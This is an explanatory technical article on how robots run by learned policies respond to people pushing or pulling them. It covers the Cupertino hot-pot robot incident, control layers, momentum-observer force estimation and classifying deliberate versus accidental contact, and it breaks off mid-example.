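# Physical human override of robots run by learned policies

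## What it means for a robot to give way to a person

Physical human override means using one's hands to change or end what a robot is doing. A person pushes, pulls or holds the machine, and it moves with them instead of carrying on. Spoken orders and button presses reach a robot through channels that engineers built for commands, while a hand on the arm reaches it as force. This difference matters more as humanoid robots come closer to the public. Agility, an Oregon maker, still runs its humanoids inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, while other companies plan to put theirs in people's homes. Many of these machines run on learned behaviour, and whether they give way to a hand depends on how their makers trained them.

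A video that spread in March 2026 showed a humanoid robot that did not give way to people. The robot, wearing an apron, was dancing beside a table at a Cupertino, California, branch of Haidilao, a Chinese hot-pot chain, when its hands hit the table and sent chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee struggled to pull it away, and two more came to help. According to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*, the robot kept marching in place while they held it, and froze mid-move only when staff deactivated it.

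Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control", according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026). The company said that every move was preprogrammed, but that the robot stood closer to a table than usual at a guest's request and the lack of space affected its performance. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026), citing The Mercury News, reports an employee's account that someone had accidentally set off a more vigorous dance. The damage was limited to a few spilled sauces. The company's and employee's accounts are broadly compatible.

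Nobody seems to have used an emergency stop. The worker who grabbed the robot from behind was also trying to open its control app. Joanna Stern, an NBC News technology analyst, said on air that the robot had to have a kill switch, but that the staff could not use it at the time. Boran, in *The robot didn’t go rogue*, blamed the lack of a big red button, which "we just forgot to build". It remains unclear whether the robot had such a switch.

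If the company is right that nothing malfunctioned, a working robot continued its routine while three adults hung on to it. No part of its control system registered their pulling as an instruction, which is an ordinary result of how such systems are built.

### From instruction to motor

A policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into its next command, and in current robots it is usually a trained neural network. A humanoid commonly runs more than one. *HWAM* (Yang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement on a full-size humanoid made by LimX Dynamics. At the top, a task-level policy takes in camera images, a verbal instruction and the robot's current posture, and outputs a motion reference, a series of poses for the body to pass through. Engineers call a large policy of this type a vision-language-action model (VLA). Below it, a motion controller adapts those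 poses to keep the body balanced. At the bottom, motor control drives each joint towards its target angle by applying joint torque, the twisting force of a motor at an elbow, knee or wrist.

The layers run at very different speeds. On the Unitree G1, a small humanoid popular with laboratories, *Uni-VLaT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) queries the task-level policy about 2.5 times a second. Each query returns an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, here 40 steps or roughly 0.8 seconds of movement. The motion controller works through the chunk at 50 commands a second, and the motor loop runs 500 times a second. The motion controller comes from Nvidia's *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). It was trained on 700 hours of recorded human movement and can follow reference motions for crawling, boxing and dancing.

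Other builders draw the lines elsewhere. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a slow layer for scenes and language, a second layer that sets joint targets 200 times a second, and a whole-body controller that runs 1,000 times a second. Some designs do away with the split between task and motion altogether; the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists end-to-end models, which go from language straight to joint actions, beside the layered ones. The bottom layer tends to survive even then. In *SENTINEL* (2025), an end-to-end model for the G1, the network still sends target angles 50 times a second to a conventional joint controller that runs at 200, and that controller applies a textbook formula:

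torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × joint speed

The first term pulls the joint towards its target, and pulls harder the further away the joint is. The second damps the movement. Kp and Kd are constants, called gains, that an engineer chooses.

All of this depends on proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own body. *TWIST2* (2025) describes a system for collecting humanoid training data. Encoders in the robot's joints give its motion controller their positions and speeds, and an inertial sensor gives the body's orientation and rate of turn. Neither type of sensor measures outside force, the push or pull of a person or object on the robot. A hand on the robot's wrist can be detected only indirectly, when a joint is not where the last command should have put it.

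### One push on the wrist

Suppose that a humanoid is reaching for a cup, and a person takes its wrist and pushes it ten centimetres to the left.

The motors react first, within a few thousandths of a second. The measured angles now differ from the targets, so the formula produces torque back towards the old position. Kp largely sets the joint's stiffness, which is how strongly it pushes back for a given displacement. The arm feels almost locked when Kp is high and gives when it is low. The arm can also give with the gains unchanged if the target moves with the hand. *CompliantBot* (Li, Zhu et al., 2026), a method for training humanoids to yield, kept the gains fixed, so the policy had to produce all the yielding by moving its targets.

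The motion controller sets those targets, and it receives the new joint angles at its next update, at most a fiftieth of a second later. It can set the next targets past the arm's intended position, in the direction opposite the pull, which makes the motors push harder against the person. Or it can let the targets move with the wrist and, if the pull continues, turn the torso or take a step. It cannot simply go limp, because the same network keeps the robot upright and pulling on a standing humanoid's wrist also affects its balance.

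The task-level policy is the last to respond. Until it produces a new chunk of actions, the robot keeps executing the old one, which still ends at the cup. The policy then receives a new camera image and the arm's new posture. If it was trained to treat a displaced arm as just a new starting point, its next chunk leads from there back to the cup. To yield at this level, the policy would have to change the plan by waiting, going around the person, or leaving the cup alone.

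A light touch may not reach the top layer. Wang and colleagues gave their robot a task in which it had to start walking within a second of a person touching its back, and stop within a second of release. A version without touch sensors succeeded in none of 20 trials, while the same kind of policy with a pressure-sensitive textile skin succeeded in 85 per cent. The proprioception of the version that failed was limited to joint positions and the direction of gravity, which a tap on the back barely alters. It had no measurements of motor torque, so the result does not show whether a policy with richer measurements of its own motors could do the task.

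Each layer responds separately, so one can yield while another does not. If the motion controller is soft but the task policy is unchanged, the arm gives way while the person pushes and returns to the cup when the person lets go. Li and colleagues want roughly this behavior. In their motion-tracking experiments, the reference motion keeps advancing during the pull, and after release the robot rejoins it at the current point. This suits a person who only needed to get past, but a person who wanted the robot to leave the cup alone would have to keep holding its wrist.

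### Four reasons to take hold of a robot

"Giving way" therefore covers several different wishes, and they make different demands on the layers.

A person may want the robot to stop all motion immediately and stay stopped. Or they may want to move it aside briefly, for example in a narrow corridor, and then let it carry on. A soft motion controller can handle the second case alone, because the task has not changed.

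Correction requires more of the robot. Someone who tilts the robot's hand so that it carries a full cup upright wants the robot to continue the task differently, and to keep doing so after they let go. The information therefore has to reach the task-level policy and stay there. In a takeover, the person controls the task instead of the robot. They steer the arm and decide where the cup goes, and the robot's own goal should not affect the motion until they hand back control. A soft arm that keeps drifting towards its old goal does not meet that standard.

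An emergency stop only lets a person halt the robot's motors or cut their power. It takes control of the arm away from the robot without giving it to anyone else. If the robot stops while leaning on a table, it stays there until somebody moves it. The person also cannot use the button to show how they would have liked the robot to carry a cup.

Cutting power to a two-legged robot can be dangerous because it needs its motors to stay upright, whereas a wheeled or bolted-down machine mostly stays where it is. Some humanoids now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Journal that if one loses power, "it can fall over and crush you." Makers have begun to design around the problem. Neura Robotics says that its 176-pound humanoid will try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapse onto itself. Dexmate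 mounts the arms on a heavy wheeled base instead of legs. Both companies were describing their own products at a trade fair, so their accounts are better evidence that the industry takes the problem seriously than that the remedies work.

In Cupertino, the staff first tried to pull the robot. If it had moved with them, it would have ended up about a metre from the table, still dancing, and that might have been enough, since the diners were laughing and filming. Instead, the staff had to either wrestle it or use an app. But moving when pulled would have shown only that the robot responds to being pulled. Corrigibility is a much broader requirement. A corrigible robot accepts correction, interruption and shutdown by authorised people without resisting or evading them.

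### What changes when the behaviour is learned

In a hand-coded robot, a programmer can write a rule that softens the arm when the outside force at the wrist passes a threshold, and anyone with access to the program can find that threshold and change it. Figure says that its learned whole-body controller, a network of 10 million parameters, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Such a network has no explicit rule for yielding, but it still responds to a push in some way, because it produces a command for every set of joint measurements. Training determines that response, even if nobody considered pushes during training.

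Engineers train policies in two main ways. Most motion controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries out movements, usually in simulation, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring movements more likely. Task-level policies are usually trained with imitation learning, in which engineers record people doing a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and adjust the network until its actions match the recordings.

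Reinforcement learning creates a bias against yielding when the reward is for accuracy. A motion controller is rewarded for staying close to the reference motion, and a person who moves the robot's arm lowers that reward. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, adding pushes to the training without changing the rewards made the robot resist more. They applied steady pulls of 5 and 10 newtons to a G1 following recorded motions; 10 newtons is about the weight of one kilogram. The pulled part of the body moved 10 centimetres on average under the ordinary controller and 6.8 centimetres under the one trained with pushes. It moved nearly 19 centimetres when they also changed the reward to favour a lower force over accurate tracking during a pull.

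Each version was trained only twice, but the gaps between versions are many times larger than the variation between runs. The order was the same for a walking robot under steady pulls. It did not hold when a spring pulled on the walking robot's wrist. In that test, the push-trained controller moved slightly further than the ordinary one, though it also bore a higher force.

One of their trials resembles the restaurant scene. A spring starts pulling steadily on a simulated G1's wrist while the robot is dancing. With the ordinary controller, the robot resists, the force increases, and it falls over. With the controller trained to yield, its arm moves with the spring and it stays on its feet. The press reports from Cupertino describe the choreography but not the controller, so the simulation can't explain what happened there. It does show that a motion controller that is working correctly can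 keep following the dance until the robot falls, even when no rule requires it.

With imitation learning, the problem is more often a gap in the recordings. If no demonstration includes a hand on the robot's wrist, the policy has no example to copy and does whatever the network happens to extrapolate. A small set of demonstrations can fill the gap. For the back-touching task, Wang and colleagues used 63 recordings, totaling 18 minutes, with the instruction to walk forward during contact and stop on release. The robot learned to treat a hand on its back as a signal to walk. Because that meaning came entirely from the examples, the same effort could presumably have taught it to stand still instead.

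Choosing among policies after training can favor the same behavior as the reward. Wang and colleagues chose among saved versions of their policies by performance on the real robot, and they counted any human intervention or emergency stop as a failure. This is a sensible way to measure whether a robot can do a job unaided, but it gives no credit to a policy that yields when somebody takes the robot's arm.

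## Estimating the force a person applies

A force estimator is an algorithm that infers the force a person applies from proprioception, without a dedicated force sensor. A rule that softens an arm above a certain force needs a numerical value for that force, but a learned controller can work without one. *HumanX* (2026) argues from the equations of motion that a network given the right joint measurements can in principle sense outside force implicitly. An explicit estimate is still useful because an engineer can log it in newtons, check it against a spring scale and set a threshold on it.

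### Where the measurement comes from

The obvious instrument is a force-torque sensor bolted between the arm and the hand. Strain gauges on a metal part inside it measure the force on the hand in three directions and the torque about three axes. These sensors are expensive, and *FACTR 2* (2026), a paper on doing without them, notes that some cost more than the arm that carries them. A wrist sensor also measures only the loads that pass through it. If a person pushes the robot's forearm, the load travels through the elbow and shoulder into the body, and the wrist reading hardly changes. People do make contact above the wrist. In *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), participants met a humanoid in virtual reality and touched its shoulder most often when it stood in their way.

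Joint torque sensors close most of that gap. Each one measures the twist in a joint, on the far side of the gearbox from the motor, so a push on the forearm registers at the elbow and shoulder. Cheap arms rarely have them. The Franka arm has them and costs about $30,000, while the AgileX Piper costs $2,500 and does not. The sensors also don't read exactly zero when nobody touches the arm. On a freely moving Franka, *FACTR 2* measured an average false reading of 0.449 newton-metres (Nm) per joint. One newton-metre is the twist that one newton produces at the end of a one-metre lever.

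Most arms without torque sensors still report motor current, which is roughly proportional to motor torque. Using this signal requires no extra hardware, but a person's push reaches the motor only through the gearbox. Friction in the gears can absorb a light push, and it also makes the current rise and fall when nobody is pushing.

Tactile skin measures contact directly and locates it on the body. It can detect contact too light to disturb a joint, such as the tap on the back that only the textile-covered robot in the previous section registered. Covering a whole humanoid is difficult. In *Toward Geometry-Scalable Whole-Body Touch for Humanoids* (2026), Chen, Kohlbrenner and colleagues point out that conventional arrays of sensing cells scale badly with area, wiring and the curves of each robot. They instead print a continuous conductive sheet and reconstruct the contact from voltages at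 its edge. Skins built from separate cells also require engineers to calibrate the position of each cell, according to *WT-UMI* (2026). If full coverage is impossible, the virtual-reality study recommends starting with the upper torso, grippers and shoulders. Even a well-covered robot can miss a person pulling on a tray it is holding, because the person's hand never touches the skin.

### The momentum observer

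The momentum observer is the standard way to estimate outside force from joint measurements. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017), a survey by the researchers who developed much of the method, lists the KUKA iiwa, the Franka and the ABB YuMi among the commercial arms that use it. The original idea was to treat a collision as a motor fault that adds uncommanded torque.

Let q be the list of joint angles, q̇ the joint speeds and q̈ the joint accelerations. The arm then obeys

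M(q)q̈ + C(q,q̇)q̇ + g(q) + τ_F = τ_m + τ_ext

The matrix M(q) describes how hard the joints are to accelerate in the current posture. The C term covers the centrifugal and Coriolis forces that moving links exert on one another, g(q) is the torque due to gravity, and τ_F is the friction torque. The right side contains the motor torque τ_m and the unknown outside torque τ_ext.

Simple subtraction would give τ_ext if the accelerations were available. They usually aren't. Differentiating the joint encoders' noisy position signal twice produces a very noisy acceleration. The observer avoids this by working with the arm's generalized momentum:

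p = M(q)q̇

This needs only positions and speeds. By the product rule, its rate of change is ṗ = M(q)q̈ + Ṁ(q)q̇. Substituting M(q)q̈ from the equation of motion gives

ṗ = τ_m + τ_ext − τ_F − g(q) − C(q,q̇)q̇ + Ṁ(q)q̇

A property of robot arms, Ṁ = C + Cᵀ, then merges the last two terms:

ṗ = τ_m + τ_ext − τ_F − g(q) + C(q,q̇)ᵀq̇

The acceleration has gone. Everything on the right except τ_ext comes from a measurement or from the model. The observer adds up these known terms over time, compares the total with the momentum that the arm actually has, and outputs the gap, scaled by a gain K, as a residual r:

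r = K [ p − p(0) − ∫ (τ_m − τ_F − g + Cᵀq̇ + r) dt ]

The r inside the integral keeps the residual from growing without limit. Differentiating both sides and inserting the expression for ṗ cancels all the known terms and leaves

ṙ = K(τ_ext − r)

So the residual rises while it is below the outside torque, falls while it is above, and settles at that torque. Engineers choose K as a diagonal matrix, with one gain per joint, so each joint's residual follows only the outside torque on that joint. *A Virtual Sensor for Collision Detection and Distinction with Conventional Industrial Robots* writes the same equation as a low-pass filter, so the residual reproduces slow changes in outside torque and smooths out fast ones. Short derivations that leave out friction, such as the one in *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (Galbally and Jorda, 2018), end with the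 same equation.

### Twenty newtons on one joint

Take an arm with a single joint. A person pushes it sideways with 20 N, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, at a point 0.4 m from the joint's axis. The outside torque is 20 × 0.4 = 8 Nm. Suppose that K is 25 per second and that the robot counts anything above 4 Nm as contact. If the push begins suddenly and stays constant, the residual follows

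r(t) = 8 × (1 − e^(−25t))

The residual passes 4 Nm when e^(−25t) falls to one half, at t = ln 2 / 25, or about 28 milliseconds. A motion controller that sends 50 commands a second sends one or two more in that time. *Collision Detection of a HEXA Parallel Robot Based on Dynamic Model* uses the same scheme on a six-legged platform robot, where the residual climbs with a time constant of 1/K until it crosses a threshold.

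The threshold also sets the weakest push that the robot can detect. At 0.4 m from the axis, this is 4 N·m / 0.4 m = 10 N. With a push of exactly 10 N, the estimated torque would approach the threshold without crossing it, while a push of 12 N would cross it after 72 milliseconds. At 0.1 m, the person must push with more than 40 N, so the robot is four times less sensitive there than at 0.4 m.

Short contacts can also go undetected. If the 20 N push lasts only 20 milliseconds, the residual peaks at about 3.1 Nm and then falls. Raising K to 100 would make this push detectable and cut the detection time for the steady push to 7 milliseconds, but it would also let more measurement noise into the residual.

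### From joint torques to a force

With one joint, torque is force times distance. With several, the distance becomes a matrix, the Jacobian J(q), which converts joint speeds into the velocity of a point on the arm: v = J(q)q̇. The power that a hand delivers at the contact point must equal the power that arrives at the joints, F·v = τ_ext·q̇, and it follows that

τ_ext = J(q)ᵀF

An estimator has to solve this equation for the force, given the torques. This is difficult because J depends on where the person touches the robot, and Haddadin and colleagues note that this contact point is usually unknown.

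On an ordinary arm, software can at least tell which link a person is pushing. A push loads only the joints between the contact and the base, so the last joint whose torque exceeds its threshold shows which link it is (Mohammad, Schappler and Ortmaier, 2023, *Collision Isolation and Identification Using Proprioceptive Sensing for Parallel Robots*). The software then calculates the force and moment at a known point on that link that would produce the measured torques. Together they define the line through the link along which the force acts. The line crosses the link's surface twice, once where the force would be a push and once where it would be a pull.

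When a force could be either a push on one side of the arm or a pull on the other, collision software assumes a push, because a table can't pull. A person gripping the arm can pull it, so an estimator designed for collisions may get the direction and size of the pull right but place the hand on the wrong side of the arm. A person can also twist the arm, which breaks the assumption that contact occurs at a single point and exerts a force but no moment.

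The calculation also needs enough joints. For an arm that moves in a plane, there are three unknowns, two components of force and one moment, so Galbally and Jorda require at least three joints between the hand and the base. In three dimensions, there are six unknowns. In their simulation of a four-joint planar arm, the estimates for a contact on the fourth link were accurate to within 1 cm and 0.5 N. When they moved the contact to the second link, the estimated position moved back and forth along the link and the estimated force changed with it. A strong push near an axis can produce the same torques as a weaker one further out. In the single-joint example, 80 N at 0.1 m also gives 8 Nm.

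A force produces no torque about a joint if it points straight at the joint's axis or runs parallel to it. A person who takes a fully stretched arm by the hand and pulls along its length may therefore barely change the torque at the joints that would bend it. If the arm is bolted down, its structure carries the load, but on a standing humanoid the pull also reaches the body and feet, and the inertial sensor can detect the sway.

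More measurements do not remove every ambiguity. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SixthSense*, trained a network to estimate contact anywhere on a Unitree G1 except the feet, using a one-second history of joint positions, speeds, motor torques and inertial readings. They constructed 20 cases in which contact on either of two neighbouring links produced indistinguishable measurements. The network can generate many estimates from the same data, and with 200 draws it identified both possible links in all 20 cases. For one push on a walking robot's left elbow, it put the contact at the elbow in 58 per cent of draws, at the shoulder in 37 and at the wrist in 5, so a system that had to act on a single answer would be right, but only narrowly. Iskandar, Eiberger and colleagues (2021), in *Collision Detection, Identification, and Localization on the DLR SARA Robot*, took a hardware approach, using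 an arm with redundant sensors.

### Friction, payload and the ground

The derivation assumed a perfect model of the robot. With an imperfect model, the residual converges on the outside torque plus the model's errors, and the observer cannot separate the two. In *Practical Aspects of Model-Based Collision Detection*, Mamedov and Mikhel (2020) compared several observers and worked through the whole procedure on a UR10e industrial arm. They concluded that accurate detection depends critically on identifying the model, while engineers can choose among observers mostly by computing time and ease of tuning.

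On arms without torque sensors, friction is the largest source of error in the force estimate. It depends on speed, temperature and the joint's recent motion, and it changes sign when the joint reverses. Manufacturers' design files normally leave it out. An unmodelled friction torque of 1.5 Nm would look like a force of nearly 4 N applied 0.4 m from the joint. In *Disturbance Recognition and Collision Detection of Manipulator Based on Momentum Observer*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measure friction with the observer itself, fit a model to the result, and subtract the modelled friction during normal operation.

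An object in the hand causes a different error, because gravity pulls on it for as long as the robot holds it. If the single-joint arm is level and picks up a one-kilogram jug at 0.4 m without updating its model, the weight adds 3.9 Nm, just short of the 4 Nm threshold. A downward touch of well under one newton then sets off the detector. An upward push must cancel the weight and then exceed the threshold in the other direction, which takes about 20 N.

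On a legged robot, the ground also pushes on the feet. These forces can be far larger than those at the hand, and both enter the same whole-body equation. If an estimator assigns too little force to a foot, it may make up the difference with a false pull at the wrist. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) treats the force estimated at each link as the sum of a collision force and a disturbance from all other sources, and tries to isolate the collision force.

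### False alarms and missed pushes

A threshold set below these errors makes the robot react to its own friction, while one set well above them means a person has to push hard against the robot before it detects the contact. Haddadin and colleagues call choosing the threshold a major practical problem. Raising the observer gain involves the same trade-off, because a faster observer also passes on more noise and model error. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) combines two kinds of sensor to avoid this trade-off, and describes false alarms as making industrial operation less efficient. If a humanoid becomes compliant whenever it detects a hand, a false alarm could make it drop a jug.

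Chen and colleagues tested SixthSense, the G1 estimator, in 288 recordings of a standing robot, pressing a rod against it through a force sensor. They report that it detected 86.7 per cent of the contacts and gave a false positive in 0.66 per cent of frames without contact. At 50 frames a second, that would be about 20 false positives a minute, perhaps in clusters. A simpler version of the network, which outputs one direct answer, detected 91 per cent of the contacts but gave false positives in 8 per cent of frames without contact, or about 240 a minute. For a robot that only pauses when touched, a higher detection rate might be worth some false positives, but not 240 a minute.

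Using two thresholds reduces flicker in contact detection. *FACTR 2* marks contact as starting when the estimated torque rises above a high limit and as ending only when it drops below a lower one. The paper uses this method to label training data, but the method suits live control equally well. With limits of 4 and 2 Nm in the single-joint example, the robot would keep registering contact for 55 milliseconds after the person let go, but a grip wavering around 4 Nm would not switch detection on and off.

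### Estimators with a learned part

One way to deal with an imperfect model is to learn the model from data, as *FACTR 2* does for a fixed arm. *FACTR 2* records ten minutes of movement without contact and trains a network for about a minute to predict the motor torque that each movement needs. In use, the estimator subtracts this prediction from the torque implied by the motor current and treats the remainder as external torque. The network receives a short history of joint positions, speeds and tracking errors, so it can account for effects such as friction that depend on the joint's recent motion.

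To test the method, a person pushed a Franka arm for five minutes, with the arm's torque sensors as the reference. The average error was 0.547 Nm per joint, compared with 1.471 Nm for a conventional disturbance observer. At 0.4 m from an axis, those errors correspond to roughly 1.4 N and 3.7 N. Without contact, the estimate was slightly closer to zero than the Franka's sensor reading. The method has to be retrained for other arms. It is also trained on movements without a load, so anything the gripper picks up will probably register as an outside force.

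Clean data is harder to collect on legged robots, and two 2026 papers combine the observer with a learned correction instead. *Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for an arm on a robot with wheeled legs. A momentum observer first estimates the total disturbance on the robot's body. An optimiser then divides it between the ground and the hand, given that the ground can push but not pull and that friction limits the sideways force at each contact. Finally, a network uses the last 20 time steps to correct the remaining error.

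The tests of each stage used simulated robots whose masses either matched the estimator's model or differed from it by 20 per cent. The figures are root-mean-square errors in newtons, which are averages that give extra weight to large errors.

| Estimator | Robot 20% lighter | Model correct | Robot 20% heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer, no ground limits | 17.0 | 8.7 | 16.6 |
| Observer with ground limits | 6.0 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
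| Network alone | 5.4 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Observer, limits and network | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

When the physics model is correct, it does almost as well alone as the full system does, so the network mostly helps by correcting for wrong masses. However, the network was trained on all three mass settings, so the results do not show how well it would work with an unfamiliar load.

Errors were larger on the real robot. In one trial in which it turned a valve, the force estimate was off by 4 to 5 N along the two measured axes while the robot stayed in place and by about 6.4 N while it moved. In another demonstration, a person led the robot by its hand while the controller aimed for zero force at the hand and used the estimated force to move the base. Zeng and colleagues give no force measurements for that test. They used low observer gains on the hardware. By the textbook response for those gains, the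 observer alone would take about 0.3 seconds to register half of a sudden push, which is acceptable for leading a robot around but slow for someone trying to stop an arm.

*FORGE* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar combination to the arms of a G1. Its estimator calculates motor torque from the joint controller's formula, without using torque sensors or motor current, and feeds this into a momentum observer that covers only the two arms. A network then corrects the result. The researchers pulled on the wrist with a handheld force gauge at loads of up to 20 N. In representative trials, the errors were 0.81, 1.97 and 0.87 N along the three axes, compared with 2.8 to 5.2 N for the observer alone and 2.2 to 2.9 N for a purely learned estimator.

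In a separate test at held-out vertical loads of 35, 40 and 50 N, the error grew to 8.3, 9.7 and 12.4 N, about a quarter of each load. A person pulling hard on a robot can easily apply forces this large. The controller shifts the wrist's target by half a centimetre for each newton of force mismatch, so an error of 12 N would misplace the target by about 6 cm. The estimator also attributes every disturbance of the arm to a force at the wrist, so if someone pushes on the elbow, FORGE outputs the wrist force that best fits the joint torques.

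In *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a single network together with the walking policy of a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, instead of using an observer. The network estimates the total external force on the body from the last ten observations. In simulation, its error stayed between 1.4 and 2.8 N per axis under steady forces of up to 50 N. With the real robot standing still, it estimated the 49 N weight of a dumbbell at 45.9 N, a 41 N pull at 39.7 N and a 45 N pull at 50.1 N. The estimate took about a second to settle after the researchers added or removed the dumbbell.

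The same estimate lets a person lead the robot on an elastic leash. The controller ignores horizontal forces of up to 10 N so that small estimation errors don't set the robot in motion. Above 10 N, the commanded speed is 0.05 metres per second for each newton of the total horizontal force, so it jumps from zero to 0.5 metres per second at the threshold and reaches 1 metre per second at 20 N. The robot also turns towards the person pulling.

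The walking policy uses the same force signal to carry loads, and the estimator does not distinguish a payload from a person. The researchers tested the two uses separately. They used an 8.5 kg payload, which weighs about 83 N. If the robot's body tilts by seven degrees, the part of that weight acting along the body exceeds 10 N. In leash mode, the controller would then respond as if someone had pulled, even if the force estimate were perfectly accurate.

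## Telling a takeover from an accident

An estimated force of 20 N at a robot's wrist has at least four possible causes. A person may have taken hold of the arm on purpose. The arm may have hit somebody, or somebody may have walked into it. The task itself may load the arm, as wiping a table, pushing in a plug and carrying a tray all do. The estimate may also come from friction or a payload that the estimator's model leaves out, with nobody touching the robot. Only a deliberate hold can be a takeover, but a person who grabs the arm on purpose may just be steadying themselves.

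Detecting human contact is not enough to identify a takeover. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) treats whether contact comes from a person or an object as a separate problem from whether it is intended, because people bump into robots by accident and can push them on purpose with an object such as a tray.

### Cues in the force and around it

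Collisions are fast. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the model behind the safety standards, in which the robot and the body part are two masses joined by a spring. If m_R is the effective mass of the robot at the point of contact, m_H that of the body part and k the stiffness of the tissue, the two masses act like a single one:

m = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

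The force peaks after a quarter of an oscillation, at t = (π/2)√(m/k). DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives hands a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. If a robot arm with an effective mass of 4 kg strikes a free hand of 0.6 kg, the force peaks after about 4 milliseconds. If the same arm strikes a 40 kg torso, for which the guide gives a chest stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, the force peaks after about 19 milliseconds. A person who closes a hand around a wrist and begins to pull probably needs a few tenths of a second.

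A force estimator makes this difference harder to detect. The momentum observer in the previous section's example, with a gain of 25 per second, weakens signals above about 4 hertz, but DGUV says a contact signal can contain frequencies up to 100 hertz and asks for at least 1,000 measurements a second. A motion controller that runs 50 times a second may miss the peak. To use rise time as a cue, engineers have to raise the gain and run the estimator in the faster motor loop.

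The blurring affects duration less. A bump in free space usually ends quickly because both sides recoil, whereas a grip lasts. But the force from a hand trapped between the robot and a table also lasts, as does the force from an unmodelled payload.

The direction of the force helps distinguish some of these cases. A table pushes back against the robot's movement, while a person can also pull along with it or across it. The force often changes once the arm gives way, so the robot can also test the contact by yielding slightly. Backing off a centimetre from a table ends the contact, but a person who wants to lead the arm somewhere keeps pulling.

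Where a person touches the robot also helps tell the two apart, since people who want to steer an arm tend to grip it near the hand. Robots without touch-sensitive skin can locate contact only roughly. *UniTac* (2025) estimates the position from joint sensors, with a mean error of 7.2 cm on Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot and 8.0 cm on a Franka arm. That is accurate enough to tell a forearm from an upper arm, but not to reliably tell a wrist from a hand. SixthSense, an estimator by Chen and colleagues that covers most of a humanoid's body, detected 92 per cent of contacts in simulation but identified the exact link only 35 per cent of the time.

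A camera can show whether there is a hand on the arm. Kim (2017), in *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots*, combined contact forces with laser scans of the surroundings to let a wheeled robot work out where people were touching it, and used deliberate touches as commands. A camera can't see the hand when the person stands behind the robot, as the first employee did in Cupertino, or when the robot's own arm blocks the view.

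### A learned classifier from 2021

Engineers long combined such cues with hand-tuned thresholds. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (Lippi, Gillini and colleagues, 2021) replaced the thresholds with neural networks. The robot was a seven-joint Kinova arm that wiped a table, moved bottles and mugs, and held out a mug for a person to fill.

To separate a person's touch from the forces of the task itself, the researchers first recorded a few runs with nobody touching the arm. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of bell curves, to the force expected at each moment. Five runs were enough for wiping. During the task, the software subtracts the expected force from the output of a momentum observer and treats the remainder as force from a person. A recurrent network, which retains information from earlier readings, checks every 20 milliseconds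 whether anyone is touching the arm. If so, a second recurrent network labels the contact deliberate or accidental. Both networks receive only the size of the remainder, not its direction. A depth camera that tracks the person's skeleton supplies the location of the contact.

One person provided all the training data, with 870 seconds for detecting contact and 313 seconds for recognising its type. The recognition network labelled 89 per cent of readings correctly on new data from the same person and 82 per cent on data from four other people. If the rows of the results table are the true classes, as is usual, the network recognised 89 per cent of those four people's readings from deliberate contact but only 66 per cent of their readings from accidental contact.

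Some of these errors reflect delay, because the network needs several readings to tell a blow from a grip, and each early reading can count as a mistake. In a demonstration, the software recognised a deliberate hold in less than a second.

The robot's reaction depended on whether it classified the contact as deliberate or accidental, and on where the person touched it. If a person deliberately pushed the hand, the arm behaved like a 5 kg mass moving through thick fluid, so a steady 20 N moved it at 0.2 metres per second. During this movement, the controller kept a mug within about 11 degrees of its set orientation. If the person deliberately pushed higher up the arm, the arm bent out of the way while the hand continued the task. After an accidental contact, the arm moved away until it was at least 40 cm from the person.

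The mixture model suits a scripted task better than a learned one because it predicts force from the time since the task began. A learned policy may wipe later or press harder from one run to the next, and subtracting the prediction from the measured force would then leave a remainder that looks like force applied by a person.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Later work has made more progress on related problems than on recognising intent. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection* reports 91 per cent accuracy in telling contact with a person from contact with aluminium or PVC, using only joint data. *CoPRE* (2026), which addresses weak contact on low-cost arms, calculates a contact score from the robot's state and commands. It registers contact only after several consecutive readings reach a threshold, so that brief noise doesn't trigger it.

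The commands let the detector account for the robot's intended actions without a fixed timetable of expected forces. But *CoPRE* detects any outside contact, including contact through an object in the gripper, and does not identify who or what caused it.

None of these figures measures how accurately a robot can tell takeovers from accidents. The closest is the 82 per cent that Lippi and colleagues measured on four strangers, but they counted any voluntary push as deliberate, whether or not the person wanted to take over the task. The evidence on humanoids is thinner. Chen and colleagues demonstrated a robot that stands up when a person pulls its arm, using a state machine, which is a list of situations with a fixed rule for each. This can work well with a mediocre classifier because little else is likely to register as a pull while the robot is waiting for one, but many other contacts could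 register as a pull on a robot wiping tables in a busy restaurant.

### One takeover in a hundred contacts

Suppose that one contact in 100 is a takeover, and that a classifier is 95 per cent sensitive and 95 per cent specific. It recognises 95 per cent of takeovers, and correctly dismisses 95 per cent of everything else. Over 10,000 contacts:

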